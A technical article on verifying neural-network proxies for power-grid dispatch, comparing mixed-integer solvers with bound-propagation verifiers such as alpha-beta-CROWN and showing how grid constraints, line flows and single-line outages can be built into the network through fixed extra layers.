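Power-system researchers first used this encoding on classifiers. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* checks whether any operating point within a given distance of a reference point changes the network's classification from safe to unsafe, or finds the distance to the nearest such point. Both results are useful for a classifier, but an operator who relies on a dispatch needs to know how large an overload can be.

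Venzke and colleagues therefore made the violation the objective, maximising the largest excess in megawatts over any generator or line limit across all permitted loads. On the 300-bus grid, whose maximum load is 23,526 MW, the worst line overload averaged 3,449 MW over five neural networks, about five times the largest overload among the samples.

Each network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. On average over seven grids, a laptop took 3.4 minutes to tighten the bounds and 1.4 minutes to solve the programs for generator and line violations. Part of this speed came from training, which set 80% of the weights to zero. In the earlier work on classifiers, such sparsity had cut the average solving time from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of optimisation over trained networks, also notes that the training procedure can greatly affect how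 hard a network is to optimise over.

Venzke and colleagues also took a shortcut that weakens the guarantee. They fixed an average of 56.5% of neurons as always on or always off because no training or test sample had switched them. An untested load could still switch one of these neurons. The program would then exclude that load or misrepresent the network there, and the computed worst case may be too small. Their results, including the clean one for the lines of the 57-bus grid, hold only if this never happens. Fixing a neuron only when proven bounds show that it cannot switch avoids the problem.

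### Grids with more than a thousand buses

Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024) then moved to larger problems in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*. Their proxies predict every generator's output and clip it to the generator's limits, which takes two extra ReLUs per generator. The clipped outputs always respect these limits, but total generation may not match total load. The researchers computed the worst mismatch and, separately, the worst overload of any line, with each load varying between 60% and 100% of nominal.

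The solver finishes when the worst violation found so far meets the ceiling that no violation can exceed, and Nellikkath and colleagues worked on both. To raise the worst violation found, they took the fifty worst samples and followed the network's gradient from each towards larger violations, then gave the results to Gurobi as starting points. To lower the ceiling, they ran α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds per ReLU and used its bounds as l and u. They also tried cutting planes, which did not help and sometimes slowed the larger cases. After at most five hours per problem, the results were:

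| Buses | Mismatch, % of maximum load: worst sample | worst found | ceiling | Line overload, % of capacity: worst sample | worst found | ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.24 | 14.39 | 14.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 793 | 8.68 | 29.71 | 61.76 | 20.87 | 36.16 | 64.27 |
| 1,354 | 24.48 | 24.69 | 24.69 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2,869 | 11.91 | 23.01 | 77.75 | 17.02 | 42.45 | 123.54 |

The mixed-integer program solves the 300-bus and 1,354-bus problems exactly. On the 1,354-bus grid, the proxy's average mismatch was 0.16%, but at least one permitted load pattern produces a mismatch of about 30,000 MW. The line figures warrant some caution because the flow formula in effect sends any mismatch to a reference bus without checking whether that bus could absorb it.

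After five hours on the 300-bus grid, the ceiling on the mismatch was 41.33% with interval arithmetic and 31.25% with the tighter bounds from short MILP runs. The gradient search was almost as valuable as the tighter bounds. It came close to the worst violation on every grid, and five hours of branch and bound raised the violation it found by less than one percentage point.

The number of buses predicted difficulty poorly. The mismatch problem took 147 seconds on 1,354 buses and 7,595 seconds on 300, and the solver did not close the gap on 793 buses, although all three neural networks had three layers of 50 neurons. The line problem took 1.6 seconds on 300 buses and 2,114 seconds on 1,354. These times evidently exclude the bound computations, which at 10 seconds per neuron would take 25 minutes for 150 neurons if run one after another. The published results with the older bounds are inconsistent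 for line overloads on the 1,354-bus grid. According to the timings, the solver finished in about two hours, but according to the ceilings, a gap remained after five.

### Verifying the cost of a dispatch

A dispatch that satisfies every limit can still cost more than necessary. The verifier therefore has to check the difference in cost between the predicted dispatch and the cheapest one. Finding the cheapest dispatch is an optimisation problem that changes with the load, so the verifier's search over loads contains a second, inner optimisation problem.

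Suppose a cautious proxy for the ring predicts g₂ = max(0, 2.5d − 180), which never overloads a line when d is between 60 and 90 MW. Each megawatt moved from the cheap generator to the expensive one adds $30 per hour, so the excess hourly cost in dollars is 30 times the difference between the predicted and optimal g₂. The optimal g₂ is the smallest value that satisfies g₂ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≥ 2d − 150.

The traditional method replaces the inner problem with its optimality conditions. These conditions give each inequality a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the optimal cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. Either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero, and encoding that choice takes one 0/1 variable and one large constant M. The ring needs only two more 0/1 variables, but a real grid has two inequalities for every line and every generator. Venzke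 and colleagues used M = 100,000 throughout and checked afterwards that it had not distorted the answer. The check is necessary because solvers allow tiny errors in 0/1 variables, and an error of 0.00001 multiplied by 100,000 shifts a constraint by one unit. On the 118-bus grid, their programs for excess cost and for distance from the optimal dispatch took 25.6 minutes. On 162 and 300 buses, they did not finish within three hours.

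Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, showed that the optimality conditions are unnecessary. Their formulation asks only that the comparison dispatch be feasible, and lets the verifier choose it:

maximise (cost of the predicted dispatch) − (cost of y), over all permitted loads and all feasible y

In the solver's final answer, y must be the cheapest feasible dispatch for its load, because replacing a more expensive y with a cheaper one would increase the objective. In the ring, the solver selects a load of 90 MW, where the proxy predicts g₂ = 45, and sets the comparison dispatch to g₂ = 30 because any larger value would shrink the difference. The worst excess cost is 30 × 15 = $450 per hour.

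The argument works because the search for the worst load and the search for the cheapest dispatch both push the objective in the same direction. This does not hold for other quantities, such as the largest correction that a prediction could need to become feasible, which Tekeler (2026) seeks in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*. The correction for each load is the shortest distance to a feasible dispatch, but the verifier maximises that distance over all loads. Maximising over feasible dispatches as well would select a distant one and exaggerate the error. Tekeler therefore had to rewrite the inner problem using duality, which produced a non-convex program. Gurobi solved it exactly for 3 and 14 buses but left an optimality gap of at least 55% for 37 buses.

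Chen and colleagues tested proxies that end in a repair layer, which adds the same amount to every generator's output, subject to the generator's limits, until total output equals total load. The MILP represents this layer exactly, with the added amount as an unknown that power balance determines. Overloads remain possible but are heavily penalised in the objective, so "cost" here includes that penalty. The allowed loads are more realistic than a box. A common factor scales them all by up to ±u, and each can then deviate by a further 5% of its reference value, which linear constraints can also express.

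On the 1,354-bus grid, the compact version needed 1,353 binary variables, compared with 7,281 for the traditional one. On 300 buses, it cut the solving time from 1,303 to 421 seconds with u = 2%, and from 4.9 to 2.9 hours with u = 5%. Neither version finished within six hours on 300 buses with u = 10% or more, or on 1,354 buses with any u, including zero. For the 1,354-bus grid with u = 20%, the worst excess found was about $579,000, and the ceiling on the excess was $236 million.

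On the 300-bus system, the search for bad cases also fails. With u = 5%, the compact version proved a worst excess of $651,163. The u = 10% region contains all the loads in the u = 5% region, so its worst excess must be at least as large, yet six hours of search found nothing above $596,984. Starting the solver from the smaller region's worst case would have avoided this shortfall with no extra computation.

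The compact form also applies when the inner problem has on/off decisions, for which no such optimality conditions exist. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With 80 items, they solved it exactly when the values and the limit varied by up to 5%, but not when the variation was 10%.

### Checking each prediction as it arrives

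An operator who can fall back on a conventional solver may not need to know the worst case in advance. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) train one network to predict the dispatch and another to predict the multipliers. In a linear program, any permitted set of multipliers gives a lower bound on the optimal cost, so the predicted dispatch can exceed the optimal cost by at most the difference between its own cost and this bound. The system accepts the dispatch if this difference is within a tolerance set by the user, and otherwise uses the conventional solver.

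At a load of 80 MW in the ring, the cautious proxy's dispatch costs $2,200. For any multiplier μ between 0 and 30 on the constraint g₂ ≥ 2d − 150, every feasible dispatch costs at least 1,600 + 10μ dollars. If the second network predicts μ = 27, this bound is $1,870, so the proxy's dispatch costs at most $330 above the minimum; the true excess is $300. With a tolerance of 1%, the system rejects the dispatch and solves the case conventionally.

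Klamkin and colleagues ran 240,000 load cases on each of three grids. On the largest, with 9,241 buses, the combined system was 925 times faster than a solver spread over 24 processors while guaranteeing a cost within 1% of the optimum. At a tolerance of 0.5% it was at most 82 times faster, because more cases went to the solver. These speedups are averages over one distribution of loads. The guarantee covers cost but not time, and an unusual day could send many cases to the solver at once. Line overloads are again a penalised cost, so a certified dispatch may still contain a small overload if its penalty fits within the tolerance.

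Klamkin and colleagues argue that screening proxies by their worst case is too pessimistic, since the worst case is often orders of magnitude worse than the average. This is a good argument for batch studies of economic dispatch, where a solver can be run again on cases the proxy handles badly. It is weaker when there is no time to solve the case again, or when the network is a surrogate inside another optimisation problem, because the search then favours points where the network is wrong. The certificate also requires a convex problem, so it does not apply to AC-OPF or unit commitment in their exact forms.

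### Where the exact search stops

In these studies, the largest violation problem that a solver finished had 1,354 buses and 150 hidden neurons. The largest cost problem had 300 buses and a narrow range of loads. Klamkin and colleagues' two networks have 2,048 hidden neurons in total and use a smooth activation function that the four inequalities cannot represent exactly. A problem with nonlinear constraints, such as AC power flow, is also no longer a MILP.

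Within those limits, the method needs no special derivation for a new constraint, which leaves fewer chances for error. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that only MILP solvers could verify cost, because specialised verifiers did not always accept the extra constraints. An unfinished run can also be enough to reject a proxy. After five hours on the 793-bus grid, the worst mismatch was known to be between 29.71% and 61.76% of maximum load, and even the lower bound is far above the limit for an operator who can tolerate 1%.

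Accepting a proxy is harder, because the solver must lower the upper bound, which barely falls on large grids. Nellikkath and colleagues needed α,β-CROWN's bounds to close the gap on two of their four grids. Chevalier and colleagues, who compared Gurobi with α,β-CROWN on a 300-bus grid, went further and reformulated the verification problem so that α,β-CROWN, the faster of the two, could solve all of it.

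## Why fast verifiers cannot take these constraints directly

After some reformulation, α,β-CROWN could solve Chevalier and colleagues' Problem 1, which has no grid equations. Problem 2 includes power balance, line flows and outages, and the verifier could not take it as written. The obstacle is a step that the verifier repeats many thousands of times, in which it minimises a linear function over a box.

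### Replacing neurons with lines

Take a small surrogate that estimates how far a line is below its limit. Two generators serve a fixed load, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are the changes in their outputs from a schedule. All quantities are in units of 10 MW, and each input lies between −1 and 1. The weights are chosen for easy arithmetic:

f = 0.75 + max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The surrogate passes if f is never negative. Its true minimum over the box is 0.25, at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1.

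α,β-CROWN first replaces each neuron with a straight line. Neuron 1 is added to f, so a lower bound on f needs a line below that neuron. Writing z for a neuron's input, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below max(0, z). Neuron 2 is subtracted, so it needs a line above it. For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lowest such line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Neuron 2's input runs from −2 to 2, which gives z/2 + 1.

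The verifier then substitutes these lines into f to get a bound in terms of the inputs:

f ≥ −0.25 + (2α − 0.5)x₁ + (α − 0.5)x₂

In a deeper network, it repeats the substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients. It also gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it keeps track of which neurons depend on the same input.

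### The minimum over a box

What remains is to minimise a linear function a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c, where each xᵢ can take any value from lᵢ to uᵢ. Nothing links one input to another, so each term can be minimised separately. If aᵢ is positive, the smallest value of aᵢxᵢ is at xᵢ = lᵢ. If aᵢ is negative, it is at xᵢ = uᵢ. If the box has centre m and extends a distance rᵢ either side of it, the minimum is therefore

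c + (a₁m₁ + … + aₙmₙ) − (|a₁|r₁ + … + |aₙ|rₙ)

This is a closed form: it gives the exact answer in one pass through the inputs, with no search. For the surrogate, the centre is zero and every rᵢ is 1, so the bound is

−0.25 − |2α − 0.5| − |α − 0.5|

The bound is −2.25 with α = 1, −1.25 with α = 0, and −0.5 with the best choice, α = 0.25. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed how to tune these slopes by gradient steps during verification. The verifier uses the same procedure to find l and u for neurons in later layers, treating each neuron as the output.

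The method's speed rests on this formula. A linear programming solver has to work through a sequence of dependent steps for every case, which is hard to run in parallel. The closed form needs only multiplications and additions, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do these for thousands of cases at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, compared the two approaches on 100 properties of an image classifier:

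| | Average time | Average number of cases examined | Properties unresolved after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for each case | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation on a GPU | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The GPU verifier examined about 1,760 cases per second, while the other verifier took about 2.3 seconds per case. Some of this difference is due to the hardware, but a verifier can take advantage of that hardware only if the calculation for each case is this simple.

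### Splitting neurons and adding a multiplier

The bound of −0.5 is inconclusive, so the verifier splits neurons into their on and off cases. Xu and colleagues split several neurons at once to keep the GPU busy. Splitting both neurons here gives four cases, and f is linear in each:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | f in this case | Minimum over the box | Minimum with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.75 + x₁ | −0.25 | 0.25 |
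| on | off | 0.75 + 2x₁ + x₂ | −2.25 | 0.75 |
| off | on | 0.75 − x₁ − x₂ | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| off | off | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Three of the minima over the box are still negative, even though no neuron needs a relaxation any more. In the third case, the split imposes the constraint 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which the box formula cannot include. The formula therefore gives a minimum at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, which lies outside this case because neuron 1's input there is 3 and the neuron is on.

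Wang and colleagues' solution is a Lagrange multiplier β, which can be zero or any positive number. The verifier adds β(2x₁ + x₂) to f. At every point that belongs to the case, this term is zero or negative, so the new function is never above f. Its minimum over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the case. The function is still linear, so the closed form applies again and gives

0.75 − |2β − 1| − |β − 1|

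The verifier improves β by projected gradient steps, which move β in the direction that raises the bound and reset it to zero if it would become negative. At β = 0 the bound is −1.25 and rises by 3 per unit of β. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves β to 0.3 and the bound to −0.35. The second moves β to 0.6 and the bound to 0.15, which is positive, so the verifier can stop. A third step would bring β back to 0.5, where the bound equals the exact minimum, 0.25. Stopping early is safe because every nonnegative β gives a valid bound.

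This speed need not reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues proved that, for given l and u on each neuron, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program. Some splits are contradictory, meaning that no input can produce that combination of on and off states. Xu and colleagues still needed a linear programming solver to detect these splits. With β, they can be detected because the bound can grow without limit.

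According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the current α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and can split nonlinear functions other than ReLU. Its core is still linear bounds combined with branch and bound.

### Equalities and inequalities that link the inputs

According to Chevalier and colleagues, α,β-CROWN could not handle equality constraints or general inequality constraints in 2023. Without support for inequalities, it also could not relax and split the grid model's on/off variables. Support for linear constraints in bound-propagation tools has since widened.

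In the surrogate, the load is fixed, so power balance requires x₁ + x₂ = 0, meaning one generator can produce more only if the other produces less. With α = 0, the linear bound on f is −0.25 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The closed form does not include the equality, so its minimum is −1.25, at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the generators produce 20 MW more than the load takes. At every balanced point, the linear bound is −0.25.

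The closed form fails because it sets each input separately, and power balance makes the inputs depend on each other. With a single equality, sorting the inputs in a suitable order would still find the minimum quickly. But a grid has many equalities, and minimising a linear function subject to all of them is a general linear program. Solving one for every case would require the heavy computation that bound propagation was designed to avoid.

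An equality also affects the lines that bound each neuron's output. Under power balance, neuron 2's input is always zero, so the neuron contributes nothing and f is never below 0.75. A verifier that computes ranges over the box uses an input range of −2 to 2 for this neuron, which puts the upper line 1 unit above the neuron's true output at zero. This error accounts for the whole gap between −0.25 and 0.75. The constraint therefore has to be included when computing the neurons' ranges as well as in the final minimisation. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) describes the same loss for ball-shaped input sets, where bound propagation draws its lines over the surrounding box and the final bound can be much too low.

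General inequalities cause the same problem. Suppose a third generator balances the grid and can absorb at most 5 MW of extra production, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. This constraint excludes the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, but the closed form would still return it.

A neuron split is also an inequality, and β handles it well. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the verifier creates β when it splits a neuron, and β applies only to the sign of that neuron's input. A generator limit or a cap on total load is not the sign of any neuron's input, so it gets no multiplier. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already extended the method to linear inequalities among neurons, but used it to tighten relaxations with cutting planes rather than to describe a physical system. Chevalier and colleagues addressed the problem by giving the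 grid's constraints multipliers as well.

Conditions on the outputs are easier to handle when they are what the verifier has to prove. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as taking a box of inputs and a set of linear conditions on the outputs. The verifier treats each condition as another function to bound from below, so the box of inputs does not change.

### Line statuses and phase angles

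A verifier can split a neuron because the neuron's input determines its state. Fixing the state either way simplifies f and provides a constraint for β.

The status sₖ of a line affects the rest of the problem only through the big-M inequalities of Problem 2, and no neuron computes it. For example, if M is 100 MW and a mixed-integer solver relaxes the status to 0.5, these inequalities let the line carry at most 50 MW.

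Only the inequalities connect the line status sₖ to the flow. A verifier could easily treat sₖ as one more input between 0 and 1, but without the inequalities, a line that is out of service could still carry power in its model, and neither relaxing sₖ nor splitting on it would change the bound. The 0/1 variables that select the worst generator in Problem 1 are easier to handle, because the smallest of several margins depends only on the neural network's outputs, and extra neurons can compute it.

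Phase angles are a further difficulty because the closed form needs a lower and an upper limit for every variable. The user sets limits on the loads by choosing the box, but the angles follow from the power flow equations and have no such limits. If an angle without limits has a nonzero coefficient, the minimum is minus infinity.

Guessing limits for the angles doesn't solve this. In the three-bus ring, the margin on the direct line is 50 − 1,000θ₁ MW. If the verifier leaves out power balance, limiting θ₁ to ±0.1 radians gives a lower bound of −50 MW, and limiting it to ±1 radian gives −950 MW. Both bounds are valid if the real angles stay within the limits, but they depend only on the user's guess and would be the same for any neural network.

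The limits still matter when a method does keep the equations. Chevalier and colleagues warn that very loose limits slow the gradient steps considerably.

### Dropping the constraints

The simplest workaround is to leave out the grid's constraints and verify the network over the whole box. Any resulting proof is still valid. For example, the surrogate's f is at least 0.25 everywhere in the box, so it is at least 0.25 at the balanced points too.

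Suppose the operator requires a reserve of at least 5 MW, so f must be at least 0.5. The verifier reports a violation at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1, where f is only 0.25. This is a false alarm, because the generators at that point produce 5 MW more than the load takes, which cannot happen. At every balanced point f is at least 0.75, so the surrogate meets the requirement with 2.5 MW to spare.

More computing time does not help, because the counterexample is genuine for the problem the verifier was given. A false alarm may end the run before any bounding starts. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which α,β-CROWN first searches for counterexamples by taking gradient steps from many starting points, moving each point back into the permitted set after every step. It stops as soon as it finds a violation. If the permitted set is a box, nothing steers this search towards balanced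 points.

The user can check a reported counterexample by comparing total generation with total load. If they match and the point also meets the other constraints, the violation is real. If they don't match, the network could be safe or unsafe. A mismatch is likely because almost every point in the box violates an exact equality.

False alarms of this kind also arise when verifying controllers for physical systems. Such a controller often has to meet a condition only within a curved region around its target state. Li, Zhong and colleagues treat α,β-CROWN as accepting only boxes, and they warn that checking the condition over the whole surrounding box will probably fail even for a controller that meets it where required. They rewrite the check so that each point in the box must either lie outside the region or meet the condition.

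Dropping a constraint is safe only if the constraint restricts the search, as power balance did on the 9-bus grid. If the network itself has to achieve power balance, that still has to be checked.

### Small perturbations and the whole operating range

Researchers developed these verifiers mainly to test whether tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) points out that grid operators instead need a guarantee for every feasible loading of the network. Bound propagation works very well for tiny image changes but much less well for the full range of feasible loadings.

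In the surrogate, for example, if each input can move by only 0.1 from the schedule, neuron 2's input runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the upper line of its relaxation is at most 0.1 too high, compared with 1 over the full range. With α = 0.25, the lower bound on f is 0.625, whereas the same method gives −0.5 over the full range. The 0.625 bound proves the 5 MW reserve without splitting or using the power balance. Around a different starting point, x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, changes of up to 0.1 leave both neurons on, so f is exactly 0.75 + x₁ and needs no relaxation.

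A wide range therefore causes three problems: the lines fit each neuron less closely, more neurons could be either on or off, and the box contains more points that the grid's constraints would exclude. The third problem is why missing constraints matter so much for grids. No point in a small box around a balanced schedule is far out of balance, but the full box includes cases where every generator is at its maximum and every load is at its minimum.

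Li and colleagues measured the first two effects in *E-Globe*, using ten images of handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, the bound with tuned slopes differed from the true minimum by 7% on average. When each could change by up to 0.1, the average difference was 502%. Each bound still took about 0.1 seconds to compute, but at the larger changes it was of little use. Exact mixed-integer solving slowed to an average of 161 seconds for those changes. A grid input rescaled to run from 0 to 1 can vary by 0.5 either side of the middle, which is five times the larger of these changes.

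Splitting can recover much of what is lost over wide ranges, at least for a network trained to handle them. Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Using lines with fixed slopes, they verified 1% of 200 images. Adding splits and multipliers raised this to 70.5%, close to the upper bound of 76.5% established by attacks.

Giraud and colleagues found something similar on a 57-bus grid. For an ordinary neural network that predicts voltages, the largest violation of a generator's active power limit in 5,000 tests was 0.10 per unit, but the certified bound was 68.89 per unit. For a neural network trained to keep such bounds small, the bound was 0.73 per unit. They attribute the large bounds mainly to loose relaxations and the 100-second time limit used for this grid.

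They also narrowed the load range step by step towards a single point at 80% of nominal. For networks that predict generator outputs directly, this brought nearly all the certified violations close to zero, and at most 5% of the original violation remained. For networks that predict voltages, substantial violations remained even in very small ranges, because the verifier also has to bound the nonlinear formulas that turn voltages into power.

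Cutting the operating range into many small boxes and verifying each one is impractical for a grid with many loads. On Venzke and colleagues' 118-bus grid, halving the range of each of the 99 loads just once would produce about 6 × 10²⁹ boxes. α,β-CROWN can split inputs this way, and Li, Zhong and colleagues recommend doing so for control problems, where a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, but their examples have only a few inputs. Splitting neurons instead avoids multiplying the input boxes, but it leaves the verifier working with wide input ranges, where the constraints it cannot take would help most.

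## Removing constraints by building them into the network

A verifier that accepts only a network and a box of inputs can still handle many of a grid's constraints if the user builds them into the network. Extra layers with fixed weights can turn the trained network's predictions into line flows, outage flows and limit violations. The verifier then works on the longer network and needs no separate constraints. This works when a constraint can be written as a formula that gives exactly one result for every input.

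### Many limits as one output

Problem 1 asks for the smallest of n margins and uses 0/1 variables to select it. Chevalier and colleagues replaced those variables with an identity:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the ReLU outputs the difference, and subtracting it from a leaves b. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and the result is a.

Take four generators with margins of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2 per unit. The first added layer compares them in pairs, and the second compares the two results:

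- 0.3 − ReLU(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1
- 0.4 − ReLU(0.4 + 0.2) = −0.2
- 0.1 − ReLU(0.1 + 0.2) = −0.2

Three ReLUs reduce the four margins to a single value, −0.2, so at least one generator is over its limit. Each ReLU eliminates one margin, so n margins need n − 1 ReLUs however the user pairs them. When a layer receives an odd number of margins, one passes through unchanged. A grid with 68 limits therefore needs 67 extra ReLUs, in seven layers.

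The identity holds for all a and b, so the longer network has the same γ as Problem 1, and there is no constant M to choose. The construction requires every margin to be a function of the trained network's inputs and outputs. If the margins have different units, dividing each by its limit makes their sizes comparable without changing the sign of the result.

An exact formula can still have a loose relaxation. Suppose two margins, a and b, each range from 1 to 5 MW. Bounding them separately proves that both are positive. In the combined form, a − b ranges from −4 to 4, so the upper bounding line for the ReLU is (a − b + 4)/2. The lower bound on the output is then (a + b)/2 − 2, which can be as low as −1 MW. Splitting the neuron restores the correct value of 1 MW, but a network with many limits may need many such splits. The alternative is to keep every margin as a separate output and bound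 them all in one batch. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the constraints of general nonlinear optimisation problems.

Chevalier and colleagues tested the combined form on a 300-bus grid, using a 10-layer proxy with 1,000 ReLUs. Each load could vary independently by up to 25% from its nominal value. The single output covered the upper limits of all 68 generators, which they scaled to five levels. α,β-CROWN ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, while Gurobi solved the original mixed-integer version and could stop as soon as it reached an answer.

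| Generator limits, % of nominal | Result | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | violated | 43 s | 6.00 s |
| 90 | violated | 37 s | 5.60 s |
| 100 | violated | 35 s | 5.71 s |
| 110 | violated | 39 s | 5.58 s |
| 120 | verified | no answer after 3,600 s | 18.03 s |

The first four runs could stop as soon as the solver found one bad load pattern, and α,β-CROWN was six to seven times faster than Gurobi. The fifth run required a proof for the whole box. α,β-CROWN finished it in 18 seconds, while Gurobi still had an optimality gap of 1,726% after an hour, so α,β-CROWN was at least 200 times faster.

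The last two rows also show that the worst violation across all permitted load patterns is more than 10% but no more than 20% above a generator's nominal limit. Further runs between 110% and 120% of that limit would narrow this range.

This result is for one proxy on one grid, and part of the speedup comes from the GPU. Chevalier and colleagues do not mention tightening the neuron bounds for Gurobi, a step that later helped Nellikkath and colleagues solve large cases exactly, so Gurobi might have done better with tighter bounds.

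### Solving the equalities in advance

Problem 1 has no grid equations. To check line limits, the added layers must also calculate flows, which depend on phase angles that the proxy does not predict. In the DC model, power balance determines these angles, so the user can solve for them before verification starts.

In the three-bus ring, let bus 3 be the reference, with θ₃ = 0, and let p₁ and p₂ be the power injected at buses 1 and 2. Power balance at those buses requires

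p₁ = 2,000θ₁ − 1,000θ₂
p₂ = −1,000θ₁ + 2,000θ₂

Solving the two equations gives

θ₁ = (2p₁ + p₂)/3,000
θ₂ = (p₁ + 2p₂)/3,000

Each flow is 1,000 times the angle difference along the line:

- from bus 1 to bus 3: (2p₁ + p₂)/3
- from bus 2 to bus 3: (p₁ + 2p₂)/3
- from bus 1 to bus 2: (p₁ − p₂)/3

The angles no longer appear, so nobody has to guess limits for them.

*Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018) gives the general procedure. One matrix, B, converts angles into injections, and another converts angles into flows. Removing the reference bus's row and column from B makes it invertible, and multiplying the second matrix by the inverse gives the *power transfer distribution factors* (PTDFs). Each factor is the change in a line's flow when 1 MW enters at a given bus and leaves at the reference bus. The factors depend only on the lines, so the user computes them once and uses them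 as the weights of a layer without ReLUs. Bound propagation handles linear layers exactly, so this layer needs no relaxation.

One equation remains, which requires total generation to equal total load. A slack generator satisfies it through another linear formula. For the cautious proxy g₂ = max(0, 2.5d − 180), the added layers compute

- the cheap generator's output: g₁ = d − g₂
- the flow from bus 1 to bus 3: (2d − g₂)/3
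- the flow from bus 2 to bus 3: (d + g₂)/3
- the flow from bus 1 to bus 2: (d − 2g₂)/3

At a load of 72 MW, the expensive generator is still off, so the cheap one produces all 72 MW and the direct line carries 48 MW. If the cheap generator is limited to 70 MW, this dispatch exceeds that limit by 2 MW, even though every line is within its own. The network predicts only g₂, so the margins must also include the slack generator's limits. Venzke and colleagues used the same linear formulas in their mixed-integer programs, and a bound-propagation verifier can use them unchanged.

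The slack formula is easy to leave out by mistake because the flow formulas give a result even when power does not balance. If a network predicts outputs of 60 and 28 MW for a load of 90 MW, the formula for the direct line gives 49.3 MW, which appears safe, but the line carries 50.7 MW once the cheap generator supplies the missing 2 MW.

Elimination is exact for a connected grid with a fixed set of lines and balanced injections. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems* (2021) notes that the DC model then has a unique set of flows. AC flows have no such linear formula, but if a network predicts voltages, as one of those tested by Giraud and colleagues does, fixed nonlinear layers can calculate the flows from them.

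The same substitution works when an equality restricts the network's inputs. In the reserve surrogate from the previous section, replacing x₂ with −x₁ leaves f = 0.75 + max(0, x₁). Bounding the neuron below by zero then gives the true minimum of 0.75 without splitting, compared with −0.5 over the original box.

With more inputs, however, the eliminated variable's limits can be harder to handle. If a third generator balances the grid, its limits apply to the sum x₁ + x₂, but a box can only limit x₁ and x₂ separately. For a proxy, these limits are requirements and add two margins. For a surrogate, they restrict the search, and leaving them out can bring back false alarms.

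### A set of flows for every outage

PTDFs are calculated for a fixed set of lines, but Problem 2 covers the loss of any one of them. If only single outages matter, the user can compute the flows after each one instead of treating line statuses as unknowns. Inverting a new matrix for every outage would be slow on a large grid, but each outage changes the matrix in a simple way that allows a shortcut.

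van Dijk, Westerbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Unified algebraic deviation of distribution factors in linear power flow*, derive it as follows. Let B now be the matrix without the reference bus, b the constant of the lost line, and ν a vector with 1 at the line's starting bus, −1 at its end bus and 0 elsewhere, again without the reference bus. The outage changes B to B − b·ννᵀ. Every row of ννᵀ is a multiple of the same vector, so this is a *rank-one* change, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

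(B − b·ννᵀ)⁻¹ = B⁻¹ + b·B⁻¹ν·νᵀB⁻¹ / (1 − b·νᵀB⁻¹ν)

When power is transferred between a line's two ends, b·νᵀB⁻¹ν is the share that flows along the line itself. For the direct line in the ring, ν = (1, 0) and the share is 2/3. The other third flows through bus 2.

These shares determine how the outage changes the other flows. If the lost line carried f MW before the outage, the flow on each remaining line changes by f times a factor equal to that remaining line's share of the transfer divided by one minus the lost line's share. When the ring loses its direct line, this factor is (1/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 1 for both remaining lines, so each gains f. In the earlier example with a load of 60 MW, f is 40 MW, so both flows rise from 20 to 60 MW.

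Applying the formula to each outage gives every flow in terms of the two generator outputs:

| Line lost | Flow from 1 to 2 | Flow from 1 to 3 | Flow from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (g₁ − g₂)/3 | (2g₁ + g₂)/3 | (g₁ + 2g₂)/3 |
| 1–2 | 0 | g₁ | g₂ |
| 1–3 | g₁ | 0 | g₁ + g₂ |
| 2–3 | −g₂ | g₁ + g₂ | 0 |

Every entry is linear, so one fixed layer can compute them all. The margin on each flow is 50 − |f|, where |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), and the layers for the minimum then output the smallest margin. The extended network computes the worst N-1 margin without line statuses, phase angles or big-M constraints.

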